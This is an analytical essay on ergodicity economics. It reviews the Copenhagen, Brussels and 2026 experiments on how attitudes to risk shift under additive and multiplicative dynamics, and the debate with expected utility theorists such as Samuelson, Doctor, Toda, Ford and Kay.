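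The multiplicative pair comes from *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post Peters wrote before the results came out. He thought it quite likely that people would use the logarithm in both sessions, because life and evolution are mostly multiplicative. He wrote that expected utility theory would be false if people switched, but that if they didn't, it might only be because attitudes to risk take longer than a few hours to change, or because participants care more about their real wealth than about the game. This test is rather forgiving of his own theory, though he did commit in advance to the values 0 and 1.

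### The first Copenhagen experiment

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested 18 people in a brain scanner on two days each. A participant began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about 155 dollars. For about an hour, she watched abstract images appear one at a time and change the sum on the screen. On the additive day, each image always added or subtracted its own fixed amount, up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image always multiplied her money by its own fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. She then made 312 choices between gambles, and each gamble had two equally likely images. She didn't see the outcomes. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of her chosen gambles at random and applied them to her money.

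The most likely values of η were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. η was higher on the multiplicative day for all 18 people, by 1.00 on average, with a 95 per cent probability that the average difference was between 0.83 and 1.17.

Their simplest analysis gives a less clear result. On each day, someone with linear utility and someone with logarithmic utility would disagree about only 25 of the 312 choices. In those cases, participants chose as logarithmic utility predicts 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day and 49 per cent on the additive day. This is a clear shift, but a growth maximiser should follow linear utility on the additive day, and participants did so only about half the time.

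Meder and colleagues also compared the growth rule with isoelastic utility, using one η for both days, and with prospect theory's value function. The growth rule was by far the most likely of the three to describe most participants best. They limit their claim to money within the game, not how people manage their real wealth.

### The economists' objections

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this study. Their main objection is that Meder and colleagues analysed each choice as if it were the only one and the participant received its outcome immediately. In fact she received only a final sum, which depended on ten gambles. Payouts were also limited to between 0 and 2,000 kroner a day. Suppose that a participant cares only about her expected payout and that the computer will apply one of the multiplicative gambles from the table above to her money ten times:

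| Expected payout in kroner | Steadier gamble | Wider gamble |
|---|---|---|
| After one round, no limit | 1,160 | 1,345 |
| After ten rounds, no limit | 4,410 | 19,400 |
| After ten rounds, at most 2,000 | 1,683 | 1,058 |

With the limit, she should take the steadier gamble, because most of the wider gamble's expected value comes from enormous payouts that she can't receive. A growth maximiser would make the same choice, but she isn't risk averse and doesn't care about growth. On the additive day, the limits of 0 and 2,000 are equally far from her starting 1,000, so their effects roughly cancel. A forward-looking person with linear utility could therefore look as if her η had risen between the two days. But the instructions that Meder and colleagues quote don't mention a limit, so it could have affected only participants who suspected there was one.

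Doctor and colleagues think it more realistic that participants couldn't work out the probabilities of their final payouts. Economists call this ambiguity, and people tend to avoid it. Repeated multiplication is harder to judge than repeated addition, which alone may have made people more cautious on the multiplicative day. Lawson concludes from this objection that the growth rule should be tested against theories of ambiguity and expected utility over many periods. Ambiguity aversion explains why η went up, but not why it went up by about one.

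Meder and colleagues left out probability weighting because every outcome had a probability of one half. But the better outcome may still get less than half the weight, and with the 1992 formula it gets 0.42. Someone with straight-line utility would then value an even chance of 90 or 10 at 43.6 and an even chance of 60 or 40 at 48.4. Both gambles are worth 50 on average, so she would seem to have a concave utility function. Part of any fitted η may therefore reflect decision weights. It's less clear that weights can explain the change between sessions, since the same person would take the wider gamble in both the additive and the multiplicative choice above.

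Ford and Kay (2023) criticise ergodicity economics more broadly in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They regard it as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology. Peters and ten colleagues take them to mean that the growth rule applies only when no measurable uncertainty remains. They answer in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that the experiments distinguish the model from expected utility theory. Ford and Kay respond in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that this reply misinterprets them and does not answer their criticism.

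If one person takes the steadier of the multiplicative gambles above ten times and another takes the wider one ten times, the second has about a 38 per cent chance of finishing richer than the first. After 160 rounds the chance is about 7 per cent. Peters and his colleagues are therefore right that a lot of uncertainty remains, but then a preference for the steadier gamble over ten rounds can't be explained by near-certainty of ending up richer. It has to come from an attitude to the remaining risk, or from a habit learned over longer periods.

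### Time pressure in Brussels

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed people the numbers instead of teaching them images. Of the 100 economics students in Brussels who took part online, 81 passed a check that they understood the bets. They made 40 choices under each dynamic, including five checks, and about half of the students saw a clock counting up beside each choice. The clock had no consequences, but was meant to make them decide more intuitively.

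The two bets in each pair had the same expected value, but one was safer. A growth maximiser is indifferent between them under additive dynamics, but always prefers the safer bet under multiplicative dynamics because it makes wealth grow faster. The clock made no detectable difference in the additive setting, but in the multiplicative setting, students with a clock chose the safer bet more often than those without one (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that people's intuitive choices tend to favour faster growth in wealth.

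This is weaker evidence for the growth rule than the Copenhagen results. The test compares students with and without a clock under each dynamic, but doesn't compare the dynamics with each other. It tests the growth rule only if we assume that people maximise growth when they hurry and do so less when they have time to think, which the rule doesn't imply. The p-value is also probably too small, because the analysis appears to treat the results for the 35 pairs as independent, although the same students answered all of them.

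The payment scheme also encouraged risk-taking, because only the six students with the highest final totals won prizes. Students without a clock may have been more likely to notice this. But the same incentive applied in the additive setting, where the clock made no difference.

### The 2026 replication

Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, repeated the Copenhagen experiment with more people and a better design. They preregistered a plan to collect data until the evidence passed a set threshold, with between 50 and 150 participants. They excluded anyone with training in finance, mathematics, psychology or similar fields, so few participants can have known the Kelly criterion.

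Both sessions took place on the same day, in random order, with a break between them. Each began with a learning task, in which the participant started with 1,000 points and saw 45 images, drawn at random from a set of nine. Her points changed on the screen while each image was showing. She did this three times, so she saw each image about 15 times. The two sessions used different images, with these effects:

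| Session | Effects of the nine images on points |
|---|---|
| Additive | −407, −305.5, −241.5, −144.5, −49, +108.5, +210.5, +309.5, +440.5 |
| Multiplicative | −57.3%, −41.7%, −35.1%, −15.9%, +0.6%, +18.4%, +44.6%, +73.9%, +116.4% |

Nobody told the participants that one set added and the other multiplied. After each run of 45 images, they answered 15 easy questions about which of two images was better for their wealth. Skjold and colleagues recruited 68 people and excluded ten, eight because they got fewer than 80 per cent of these questions right and two because they should not have been admitted. The remaining 58 had an average age of 26.

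In the main task, the participant again started with 1,000 points and made 160 choices per session. Two images appeared on the left and two on the right, and she had 2.2 seconds to choose a pair. A coin then landed on one of her two images and her points changed at once. If she was too slow, she got the worst image. Everyone received 500 kroner for taking part, plus a payment proportional to their final points. This second payment could be between 0 and 5,000 kroner and averaged 500, or about 75 dollars.

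For the group, the most likely η was 0.10 in the additive session, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.27. In the multiplicative session it was 1.06, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.46. The intervals don't overlap, and each includes the value the growth rule predicts for that session. All 58 people had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. The change appeared in both the first and the second half of the choices, so it wasn't just a result of people still learning the images.

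Participants who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44 (interval 0.21 to 0.63). Skjold and colleagues accept that people have lasting tastes for risk, although they find that the dynamic matters more. This is a concession, because the strict growth rule predicts the same η for everyone.

The new design deals with some of the earlier criticisms:

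| Criticism of the 2021 experiment | In the 2026 experiment |
|---|---|
| Participants had to guess their wealth | Wealth is always on the screen |
| Only ten choices counted | Every choice counts |
| Limits on wealth made the learning tasks differ | The learning tasks have no limits |
| Multiplication is harder to judge | Partly answered |
| Payouts had a limit | The maximum is 5,000 kroner, and controls keep wealth within a range during the choices |
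| The analysis takes choices one at a time | It still does |
| The analysis leaves out probability weights | It still does |

Skjold and colleagues checked whether multiplication was harder for people and found no systematic difference between sessions in how well they answered the easy questions. But those questions only require knowing which image is better. Choosing between gambles also requires some idea of how much better it is, which may be harder to learn when the same image is worth 184 points at one moment and 400 at another. Skjold and colleagues also found that luck, final wealth and the variability of wealth did not explain how much a person's η changed. They didn't measure how ambiguous the gambles seemed.

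### What partial pooling does to the estimates

Skjold and colleagues report an effect size of 5.98 for the rise in η, meaning that the average change was 5.98 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, and the researchers had assumed 0.5 when planning this experiment. Much of the effect's unusual size may come from the way they estimated each person's η.

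A person's 160 choices give only a rough estimate of her η. The main analysis therefore uses partial pooling, which estimates the individuals and the group together and lets each inform the other. In a simple version, if y is the estimate from a person's own choices and m is the group average, her pooled estimate is

$$m+k(y-m),\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across people and s is the typical error in a single person's estimate. When errors are large, k is small and the formula moves each estimate most of the way to the average. This usually gives better guesses about individuals, but it also makes people look more alike than they are, so dividing the average change by the spread of the pooled estimates exaggerates the effect size.

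Suppose that η truly rises by 0.96 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people, and that a single person's estimated change has a typical error of 0.8. Then k is 0.2, and the results for 58 people would look like this:

| Changes in η | Standard deviation | Effect size | People whose η seems to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0 or 1 |
| Estimated separately | 0.89 | 1.1 | about 8 |
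| Partially pooled | 0.18 | 5.4 | 0 |

The standard deviations in this example are invented, and Skjold and colleagues pool η within each session instead of pooling the changes, but the same thing happens in their analysis. Neither the 5.98 nor the rise in all 58 people should therefore be taken at face value. Their statistical tests also treat the pooled estimates as separate measurements, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The shift itself doesn't depend on these problems, because the group estimates for the two sessions are far apart and the estimates made separately for each person also tend to rise.

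### A narrow version of expected utility theory

Skjold and colleagues also compare two models, and report that the data are about 10¹²¹ times more probable under the growth model than under the alternative, which is isoelastic utility of points in the game with exactly the same η in both sessions. This ratio only compares the two models with each other, so it depends on which alternative is chosen. Skjold and colleagues call theirs a specific interpretation of expected utility theory. It is a narrow one, because it leaves out the participant's other money, any planning over the 160 choices, and any limit on the payout.

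The comparison is also somewhat lopsided. The growth model requires the group's average η to be 0 in one session and 1 in the next, but lets individuals vary around those averages separately in each session. The rival model doesn't let a person's η vary between sessions, so even a small change in her caution for an unrelated reason counts against it. On the other hand, the growth model's two averages were fixed before anyone had made a choice, and the estimates came out close to both.

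The 2026 paper doesn't test prospect theory, whose predictions depend on the reference point. If participants compare each outcome with their current points, the 1992 value function implies that they will prefer the steadier gamble in both sessions, because the wider gambles involve larger losses. They would then seem to have an η above 0.6 throughout, which doesn't fit the additive result. But Doctor and colleagues point out that no participant could lose money overall, so the natural reference point may be a payout of zero. Every outcome is then a gain, and the value function x^0.88 is equivalent to isoelastic utility with η = 0.12, very close to the additive estimate but far from the multiplicative one. With a fixed reference point and fixed weights, prospect theory is therefore also hard to reconcile with the shift between sessions. It could explain the shift if the reference point moved,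 but someone would need to explain why it moved.

### Choosing by rank

A much simpler rule, which requires no knowledge of growth, gives the same choices as growth maximisation in these experiments. A participant could rank the nine images from worst to best, score them from 1 to 9, and choose the gamble with the higher average score. In the multiplicative choice from the first experiment, the steadier gamble consists of images 4 and 7, which average 5.5, and the wider one consists of images 1 and 9, which average 5, so she takes the steadier gamble. In the additive choice, the steadier gamble consists of images 3 and 6, which average 4.5, so she takes the wider one.

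The rule works because of how the researchers spaced the images. In the first experiment, each step up in rank added 107 kroner on the additive day and 0.2 to the logarithm of wealth on the multiplicative day. Choosing by average rank was therefore the same as choosing by growth rate.

The spacing in 2026 was less regular, but not irregular enough to distinguish choosing by rank from maximising growth. Each session had 126 possible choices in which neither gamble was plainly better. The two gambles had equal average ranks in 34 of these. In the other 92, the effects that Skjold and colleagues list imply that the gamble with the higher average rank also had the higher growth rate, in both the additive and the multiplicative session. Someone who chose by rank would therefore make the growth-optimal choice in all 92, and the fitting should give her an η near 0 in the additive session and near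 1 in the multiplicative session.

Nothing in the experiment shows that participants chose by rank, but it is plausible. They had 2.2 seconds to compare four images, and the easy questions had given them practice in ranking. Walasek and Stewart's explanation of loss aversion also assumes that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. Skjold and colleagues ruled out a few simple habits, such as staying with the same side after a good result, but they don't list choosing by rank among them. Unlike ambiguity aversion, choosing by rank predicts the size of the change in η as well as its direction.

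The Brussels students saw numbers and had no images to rank, so this explanation doesn't apply to them in the same way. But their experiment didn't measure the shift between dynamics.

### The game and the rest of a person's money

Suppose a participant has 100,000 kroner of her own and, generously, that each point in the game pays one krone. She has 1,000 points and is about to make the last choice of the multiplicative session, between the steadier and wider gambles from the first experiment. If she has logarithmic utility of her total wealth, she compares

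$$\sqrt{100{,}820\times101{,}500}\approx101{,}159\quad\text{with}\quad\sqrt{100{,}450\times102{,}240}\approx101{,}341$$

The wider gamble is better by 182 kroner, close to the 185-kroner difference in expected value. She would need an η of about 57 to prefer the steadier one. Under expected utility theory with any ordinary η, a person who takes all her wealth into account is therefore nearly risk neutral in both sessions.

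The same is true for someone who maximises the growth of her total wealth. The images multiply only her points, and she can win at most 5,000 kroner, so the game never becomes a large part of her wealth. If η is close to 1 in the multiplicative session, she must be treating the money in the game as separate from the rest of her wealth. Earlier studies of how people combine prizes with their own money, such as the Dutch experiments that Gu and colleagues analysed, suggest that people do this.

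If people treated the game as a separate account, expected utility theory with a fixed η still can't explain the result, because η should be the same in both sessions. But the result is then weaker evidence that ergodicity economics explains ordinary attitudes to risk. The argument for the growth rule is that people face the long-run consequences of their choices, but the points in the game disappear the same afternoon. People also seem to have ignored their real wealth, which the growth rule gives them no reason to do. Peters had worried about the opposite, that real wealth would dominate their choices and hide the effect.

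### Designs that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would keep the images and factors of the multiplicative session but change how the results accumulate. In each round, the chosen image's factor would multiply a fresh 1,000 points, and the participant would receive the sum of the results at the end. Like Kelly's gambler, whose wife allows him one dollar a week, she could not reinvest her winnings. The factors would be just as hard to learn, but wealth would be additive, so a growth maximiser should switch to maximising expected value.

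A second session could use additive images with unevenly spaced amounts. At a wealth of 1,000, the factors in the first experiment change it by −550, −450, −330, −180, 0, +220, +500, +830 and +1,240. If these were fixed amounts, a growth maximiser would again choose by expected value, but someone who chose by rank would look as cautious as before. The explanations predict these values of η:

| Explanation | Ordinary multiplicative session | Fresh 1,000 points each round | Additive session with uneven amounts |
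|---|---|---|---|
| Growth within the game | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed taste for risk | the same as elsewhere | the same as elsewhere | the same as elsewhere |
| Choosing by rank | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 while wealth is near 1,000 |
| Caution because factors are hard to judge | higher | higher | lower |

The experimenters would need to state any limit on payouts and make it high enough that it rarely matters. They could also tell some participants the size of each effect, to see whether the shift in η survives when they don't have to learn it from images. To test whether participants treat the game as separate from their other money, they could change how many kroner a point is worth. This should make no difference if participants look only at their points. If they also consider their other money, η in the multiplicative session should rise as the game becomes a larger part of what they own.

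Experiments with a third dynamic would test more of the theory. For example, the growth rule predicts η = ½ under the square-root dynamic. Skjold and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people adapt to dynamics other than the additive and multiplicative ones. The spacing of the images would matter here too, because if they were evenly spaced in √x, someone who chose by rank would again look like a growth maximiser.

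## Long series of bets and the case for maximising growth

In the Copenhagen experiments, people made hundreds of choices in a row. Economists have long argued about whether the length of a series of bets should change a person's attitude to each one. In the best-known case, Paul Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. By his 1963 account, one of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would happily take a hundred such bets.

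The hundred bets gain 5,000 dollars on average. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 times or fewer, a chance of about 1 in 2,300, and he would lose more than 1,000 dollars only about 1 time in 62,000. Most people would probably like those odds. Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague was being inconsistent.

His proof works backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 bets he would rather not play the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. For the same reason he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof depends on this assumption, because if he would accept the bet once he was 5,000 dollars richer, he could consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. But if his utility function is concave and he would refuse the bet at every level of wealth,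 Rabin's argument implies that he must also refuse to risk 200 dollars on a coin toss, however large the prize.

| | One bet | A hundred bets, with no stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson's colleague | refuses | accepts |
| Expected utility, refusing one bet at every level of wealth | refuses | refuses |
| Growth under additive dynamics | accepts | accepts |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth between $200 and $10,000 | accepts | refuses |
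| Logarithmic utility, wealth above $10,000 | accepts | accepts |
| Loss aversion, judging each bet separately | refuses | refuses |
| Loss aversion, judging the total | refuses | accepts |

The growth rule doesn't explain the colleague's choice under either of the usual dynamics, and in the fourth row it produces the opposite pattern. Someone with 5,000 dollars could lose 10,000 in the series and end up in debt, where the logarithm is undefined. The chance of losing all hundred bets is less than one in 10³⁰, but a logarithmic agent can't accept any chance of such a loss.

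### Judging bets one at a time

Loss aversion fits the colleague's answers if he adds up the results before judging them. Suppose a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and leave out the curvature and the decision weights. One bet is then worth

$$\tfrac12(200)-\tfrac12(2.25\times100)=-12.5$$

and he refuses it. Two bets can end in a total gain of 400, a gain of 100 or a loss of 200, so together they are worth

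$$\tfrac14(400)+\tfrac12(100)-\tfrac14(2.25\times200)=37.5$$

and he accepts them. If he felt each result separately, two bets would be worth −25 and a hundred would be worth −1,250.

In 1995 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler proposed that investors demand such high returns for holding shares because they are loss-averse and evaluate their investments frequently, a combination the two economists called myopic loss aversion. Shares lose money in many single years but in few long periods, so a loss-averse investor will like them less the more often she checks. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that people with roughly the preferences Tversky and Kahneman had measured would find shares and bonds about equally attractive if they reviewed their investments once a year.

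Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997. In each of nine rounds, Dutch students could bet up to 200 cents on a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their stake. One group, which chose a stake and saw the result every round, bet about 50 per cent of the money on average. The other group, which fixed its stakes for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result, bet about 67 per cent. Since every round brought a fresh 200 cents and the results added up across rounds, a growth maximiser in either group would have staked everything.

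In 2005, Michael Haigh and John List found a stronger effect among professional traders in Chicago. In a 2016 field experiment by Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe, traders who saw prices less often invested 33 per cent more in risky assets. But in 2017, John Beshears and colleagues found that showing people returns less often, or over longer periods, didn't increase their investment in shares when the experiment was more like real investing. The earlier effects weakened when the researchers changed the distribution of returns or let several days pass between a choice and its result. Judging bets one at a time explains the colleague's answer well, but it's uncertain how much it matters for people's savings.

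### What the growth theorem proves

The colleague's reasoning resembles the usual argument for maximising growth, since he was willing to bet once a good result was nearly certain. Suppose the rounds are independent and alike, and a player stakes the same share of her wealth each time. Let W* be her wealth if she chooses the share that maximises growth, W her wealth if she chooses another, and g* and g the two growth rates. Then, with probability one,

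$$\frac1T\ln\frac{W^*_T}{W_T}\;\longrightarrow\;g^*-g>0$$

The probability that W* is larger than W therefore approaches one as the number of rounds T increases. This theorem does not establish how far behind the growth-optimal player is when W* is smaller than W.

In 1971 Samuelson objected that a strategy can be almost certain to win and still be the wrong choice for someone without logarithmic utility. With the toss that adds 50 per cent to the stake or removes 40 per cent of it, staking a quarter of one's wealth maximises growth, but a player with square-root utility (η = ½) prefers to stake half. The last two columns show the sure amount she considers as good as each strategy if she starts with 100.

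| Rounds | Chance that staking a quarter ends ahead | Value to her of staking a quarter | Value to her of staking half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 254 | 346 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 1.1 million | 25 million |
| 10,000 | all but 1 in 80 million | 3 × 10⁴² | 9 × 10⁵⁵ |

As the number of rounds increases, staking a quarter becomes more likely to beat staking half, and her preference for staking half also becomes stronger. In the middle row, about half of the expected utility of staking half comes from outcomes in which she would own at least 7 trillion, which have a combined probability of around 1 in 4,500.

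A more cautious player gives more weight to a small chance of a large shortfall. With η = 2, she prefers the strategy with the lowest average of 1/x. The growth-optimal strategy, staking a quarter, multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9 each round, and the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is exactly 1. She therefore regards it as no better than keeping her 100, however long the series. After 1,000 rounds it has a median of about 50,000 and only a 4 per cent chance of a loss, but the chance of around 1 in 4,500 that she will have less than 0.20 left accounts for about half of the average of 1/x. Staking an eighth is worth as much to her as a certain 2,200 or so, though it has an 80 per cent chance of ending behind the growth-optimal strategy.

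The two examples also make the preferences look rather strange. Few people would give up a probable fortune for a tiny chance of 7 trillion, and a defender of the growth rule could say that no sensible person has either utility function over such a large range. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what money is worth to people, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Toda concedes that the objection won't move anyone who rejects expected utility theory. Samuelson showed that a long series of bets gives a person with other preferences no reason to change them. He didn't show that it is a mistake to care mainly about the typical outcome, as a growth maximiser does. Toda also quotes a 1974 paper in which Robert Merton and Samuelson described how the law of large numbers had "tempted various writers" to replace every utility function with the logarithm. He complains that Peters cited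 this paper, which is quite critical of maximising growth, in a sentence about the advantages of doing so. In 1979 Samuelson restated his case in a paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable.

### A thousandfold gain in three rounds

Doctor and colleagues constructed a case in which following the growth rule for a few rounds seems absurd. Someone with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A multiplies her wealth by 10⁻³ every round, with certainty. Process B multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ otherwise. In base-10 logarithms, the expected growth per round is

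$$g_A=-3,\qquad g_B=0.9999\times1+0.0001\times(-200{,}000)=-19.0001$$

Process A has the higher growth rate but will leave her a thousandth of a cent, while Process B has a 99.97 per cent chance of leaving her 10 million dollars.

Process A, which the growth rule favours, becomes more likely than not to be ahead only after 6,932 rounds, when process B has probably had its first collapse. By then, process A would have reduced the 10,000 dollars to less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ dollars, so it would hardly matter which process was ahead.

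A growth maximiser would turn down both processes if she could, because both growth rates are negative. That doesn't help the case for maximising growth much, since it means she would rather keep her 10,000 dollars than take an almost certain 10 million.

A better reply is that no amount of money corresponds to a factor of 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If a collapse in the first round left her with one cent, the factor would be 10⁻⁶ and the expected growth of process B in that round would be 0.9999 − 0.0006 = 0.9993. She would accept, and would still prefer the first round of process B to keeping her money at any chance of collapse below one in seven. The example therefore depends on how the logarithm behaves extremely close to zero. But the decision now depends on the smallest amount she can have left, and someone has to choose that amount. If a collapse leaves exactly nothing, the growth rate is minus infinity,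 and the rule forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin.

The same issue comes up in ethics. The Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* discusses a button that has a 90 per cent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 per cent chance of ending it. Each press multiplies expected happiness by 1.8. In the post's simulation of 500 worlds that kept pressing, the last one ended in round 59. The post treats this as a reason to use growth instead of expected value for repeated gambles that risk ruin, but admits that a single press remains a problem for utilitarians. The growth rule doesn't allow for taking such a gamble a few times and then stopping, but one commenter argues that people needn't choose between never taking a gamble and taking it forever. Offered a 99 per cent chance of multiplying their money by a thousand and a 1 per cent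 chance of losing it all, they might sensibly accept once or twice and then stop.

### How long is the long run?

Toda's portfolio problem allows us to test the appeal to the long run with ordinary numbers. If the investor puts a share θ of her wealth into the risky asset (expected return μ, volatility σ) and the rest into the safe one (return r), the growth rule and expected utility theory with isoelastic utility tell her to maximise, respectively,

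$$r+(\mu-r)\theta-\tfrac12\sigma^2\theta^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad r+(\mu-r)\theta-\tfrac12\eta\sigma^2\theta^2$$

Neither expression includes the length of the investment, so an investor with η = 2 who should hold half her wealth in shares for one year should also hold half for fifty years.

Suppose again that the risky asset returns 4 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 per cent. Putting everything into the risky asset maximises growth, at 2 points a year above the safe return, while putting in half gives 1.5 points. Over 40 years, however, the fully invested person's average growth rate has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, more than six times the difference between the strategies. Her chance of finishing ahead of the person who invests half is only 62 per cent, and it would take nearly 1,100 years to reach 95 per cent.

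"Choose whatever is more likely to leave you ahead" is also an inconsistent rule for a finite series, as Samuelson pointed out in 1963. Consider three options:

| Option | Payment |
|---|---|
| A | 300 for certain |
| B | 600 with a probability of 38%, otherwise 200 |
| C | 400 with a probability of 62%, otherwise 100 |

If the payments are independent, A beats B 62 per cent of the time, B beats C 62 per cent of the time, and C beats A 62 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the rule would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Growth maximisation avoids this cycle because it gives each option a single number and ranks the options by that number. But this also means that a growth maximiser with 40 years ahead of her can't justify her ranking simply by saying she will probably end up richer.

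Some people face enough rounds for the theorem to matter. A professional gambler or an automated trading firm may place thousands of small independent bets a year, so the growth-optimal stake will usually beat a much larger or smaller one fairly soon. But for most households, the important financial risks are few and large, such as those involving a job, a house or a pension.

Taking the limit literally can also lead to odd choices. Another commenter on the forum post argues that ergodicity economics can't compare an additive gamble with a multiplicative one, because it measures the first in dollars and the second as a growth rate. Peters and Adamou do compare them, by asking which one eventually leaves the person richer. But exponential growth eventually overtakes any steady income, so a growth maximiser should choose 100 dollars in an account that pays 1 per cent a year over a salary of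 100,000 dollars a year that she can't invest. The account would overtake her total salary after about 1,420 years.

A defender might look to evolution, since lineages last much longer than people do. The behavioural economist Jason Collins takes this approach in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*. Suppose the coin toss affects how many offspring a person leaves, with heads increasing the surviving copies of a gene by half and tails reducing them by 40 per cent. If a drought or a flood makes the toss the same for everyone, the number of copies falls by about 5 per cent a generation in the long run, and natural selection favours people who avoid the gamble. If each person's luck is independent and the gene has many carriers, the number of copies rises by 5 per cent a generation, the average over the population, because some carriers' gains make up for others' losses.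 Selection then favours people who take the gamble. The evolutionary argument therefore supports caution about risks that a whole population shares, but much less about the private risks in most of the cases here.

### Whether expected utility theory assumes ergodicity

Besides recommending growth, Peters claims that economists made an error. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he writes that the standard theories make an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He objects to averaging over parallel worlds because he can't "harvest the average psychological consequences of the actions of my multiverse clones". In his 2011 paper on the St Petersburg game, he had argued that such an average is meaningful only if many people play independently and share their winnings, or if it happens to equal what one person gets over time.

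Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody has to receive an expected utility, and that in every uncertain decision people imagine outcomes that may never happen. They also argue that Peters himself has to assume ergodicity to equate the expected change in v with its long-run average, whereas expected utility theory makes no assumption about processes over time.

We can check this with a hundred rounds of the coin toss at full stakes. An economist who applies expected utility theory works out the probability of every possible final fortune and averages the utilities. This calculation includes the median fortune of 0.52 and the 86 per cent chance of a loss, and someone with logarithmic utility refuses to play. The economist never assumes that the player's wealth will grow like its expected value. A player with a linear utility function would accept, but the economist would still know that the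 player was very likely to lose nearly everything.

Peters's complaint applies to anyone who treats expected wealth as a forecast of what one person will have, but not to expected utility theory in general. In his 2019 article, he also describes the theory more generously, as having "unknowingly" created an ergodic quantity by transforming wealth. That is correct for the logarithm under multiplicative dynamics, and it's hard to see how a theory could do this and also be wrong for assuming ergodicity. *Nature Physics* published Peters's answer, *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), on the page after the criticism, but the two sides still disagree.

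Doctor and colleagues also object to the importance that Peters gives to time. They write that time is everywhere, but so are risk, other people and molecules, and a physicist could just as well claim that economists should study molecules. This is a little unfair, because wealth does compound and decisions do have later consequences. They argue more specifically that people spend their wealth during their lives rather than simply maximising what they have at the end, and that they want to spend more while raising children and to avoid sudden drops in income.

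### The charge of pseudoscience

Toda turns the point about spending into a test. A person lives for three periods, youth, middle age and retirement, with income Y_t in each. She decides how much to consume, C_t, and what share of her savings, θ_t, to put into a risky asset with gross return R_t. The safe asset has gross return R_f. Her wealth then follows

$$W_{t+1}=\left(R_f+(R_{t+1}-R_f)\theta_t\right)(W_t-C_t+Y_t)$$

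Given a person's utility function and the odds on her income and returns, an economist can calculate her best plan for spending and investing and compare it with what people do. Toda asks what someone who maximises growth would do in the same problem. If she only wants her wealth to grow, she should consume nothing, since every dollar she spends reduces it. She can use the growth rule to choose how to invest her savings, but she needs something else to decide how much to save. In the simplest long-term versions of this problem, expected utility theory with logarithmic utility of consumption leads to the same investments, and her impatience determines how much she spends.

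Toda concludes that ergodicity economics has produced few testable implications and is therefore pseudoscience. He finds that it meets many of the indicators listed in Wikipedia's article on pseudoscience. As of 2023, for example, only three of Peters's 22 published papers had appeared in journals even remotely related to economics. Toda also complains of grandiose claims, such as Peters and Gell-Mann's statement that they had resolved "the fundamental problem of decision theory".

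Even if these complaints about publication and tone are fair, the theory can be tested. Toda's own portfolio problem is a test, as he acknowledges, and the theory seems to fail it. American shares have returned roughly 8 percentage points a year more than safe assets since the 1920s, with a volatility of about 20 per cent, so the growth-optimal allocation to shares is 0.08/0.2², or 200 per cent of wealth. The theory therefore implies that everyone should borrow as much as she owns and put everything into shares. Hardly anyone does, and people differ widely in how much they invest. A defender could dispute the estimate of future returns, but would then have to explain why people's estimates differ.

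Toda dismissed the first Copenhagen experiment in a single clause, saying that other researchers had criticised it. The larger replication came out after his paper and tested values of η that the growth rule had fixed in advance. This makes the charge of pseudoscience harder to defend, whatever explains the results. A more accurate criticism would be that the growth rule makes only a few precise predictions, some of which have failed, and makes none about many things economists want to explain.

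### The exchange in Econ Journal Watch

One of Ford and Kay's main arguments in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (*Econ Journal Watch*, September 2023) is that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. This may seem surprising, because growth maximisation and logarithmic utility often lead to the same choices.

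Maximising the long-run growth rate, taken literally, differs from maximising expected logarithmic utility. Suppose someone with 100 receives a gift of 1,000 and invests it just as she would have invested the 100. Her wealth is eleven times larger ever after, but her growth rate over T years rises by only (ln 11)/T, which approaches zero as T grows. If she cares only about the long-run growth rate, she should be indifferent to the gift, and to winning or losing any single bet that doesn't ruin her. Someone with logarithmic utility prefers to have the gift. To rank single bets, a growth maximiser has to use the expected change in v over one round, as Peters does, and the long run is then only a reason for choosing that quantity.

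Ford and Kay also argue that growth theorists' criticisms of utility theory rest on a misunderstanding of how it works. Kay sums up the critique more mildly on his website, saying that growth-optimal approaches are "insufficient, on their own, to be full theories of decision-making".

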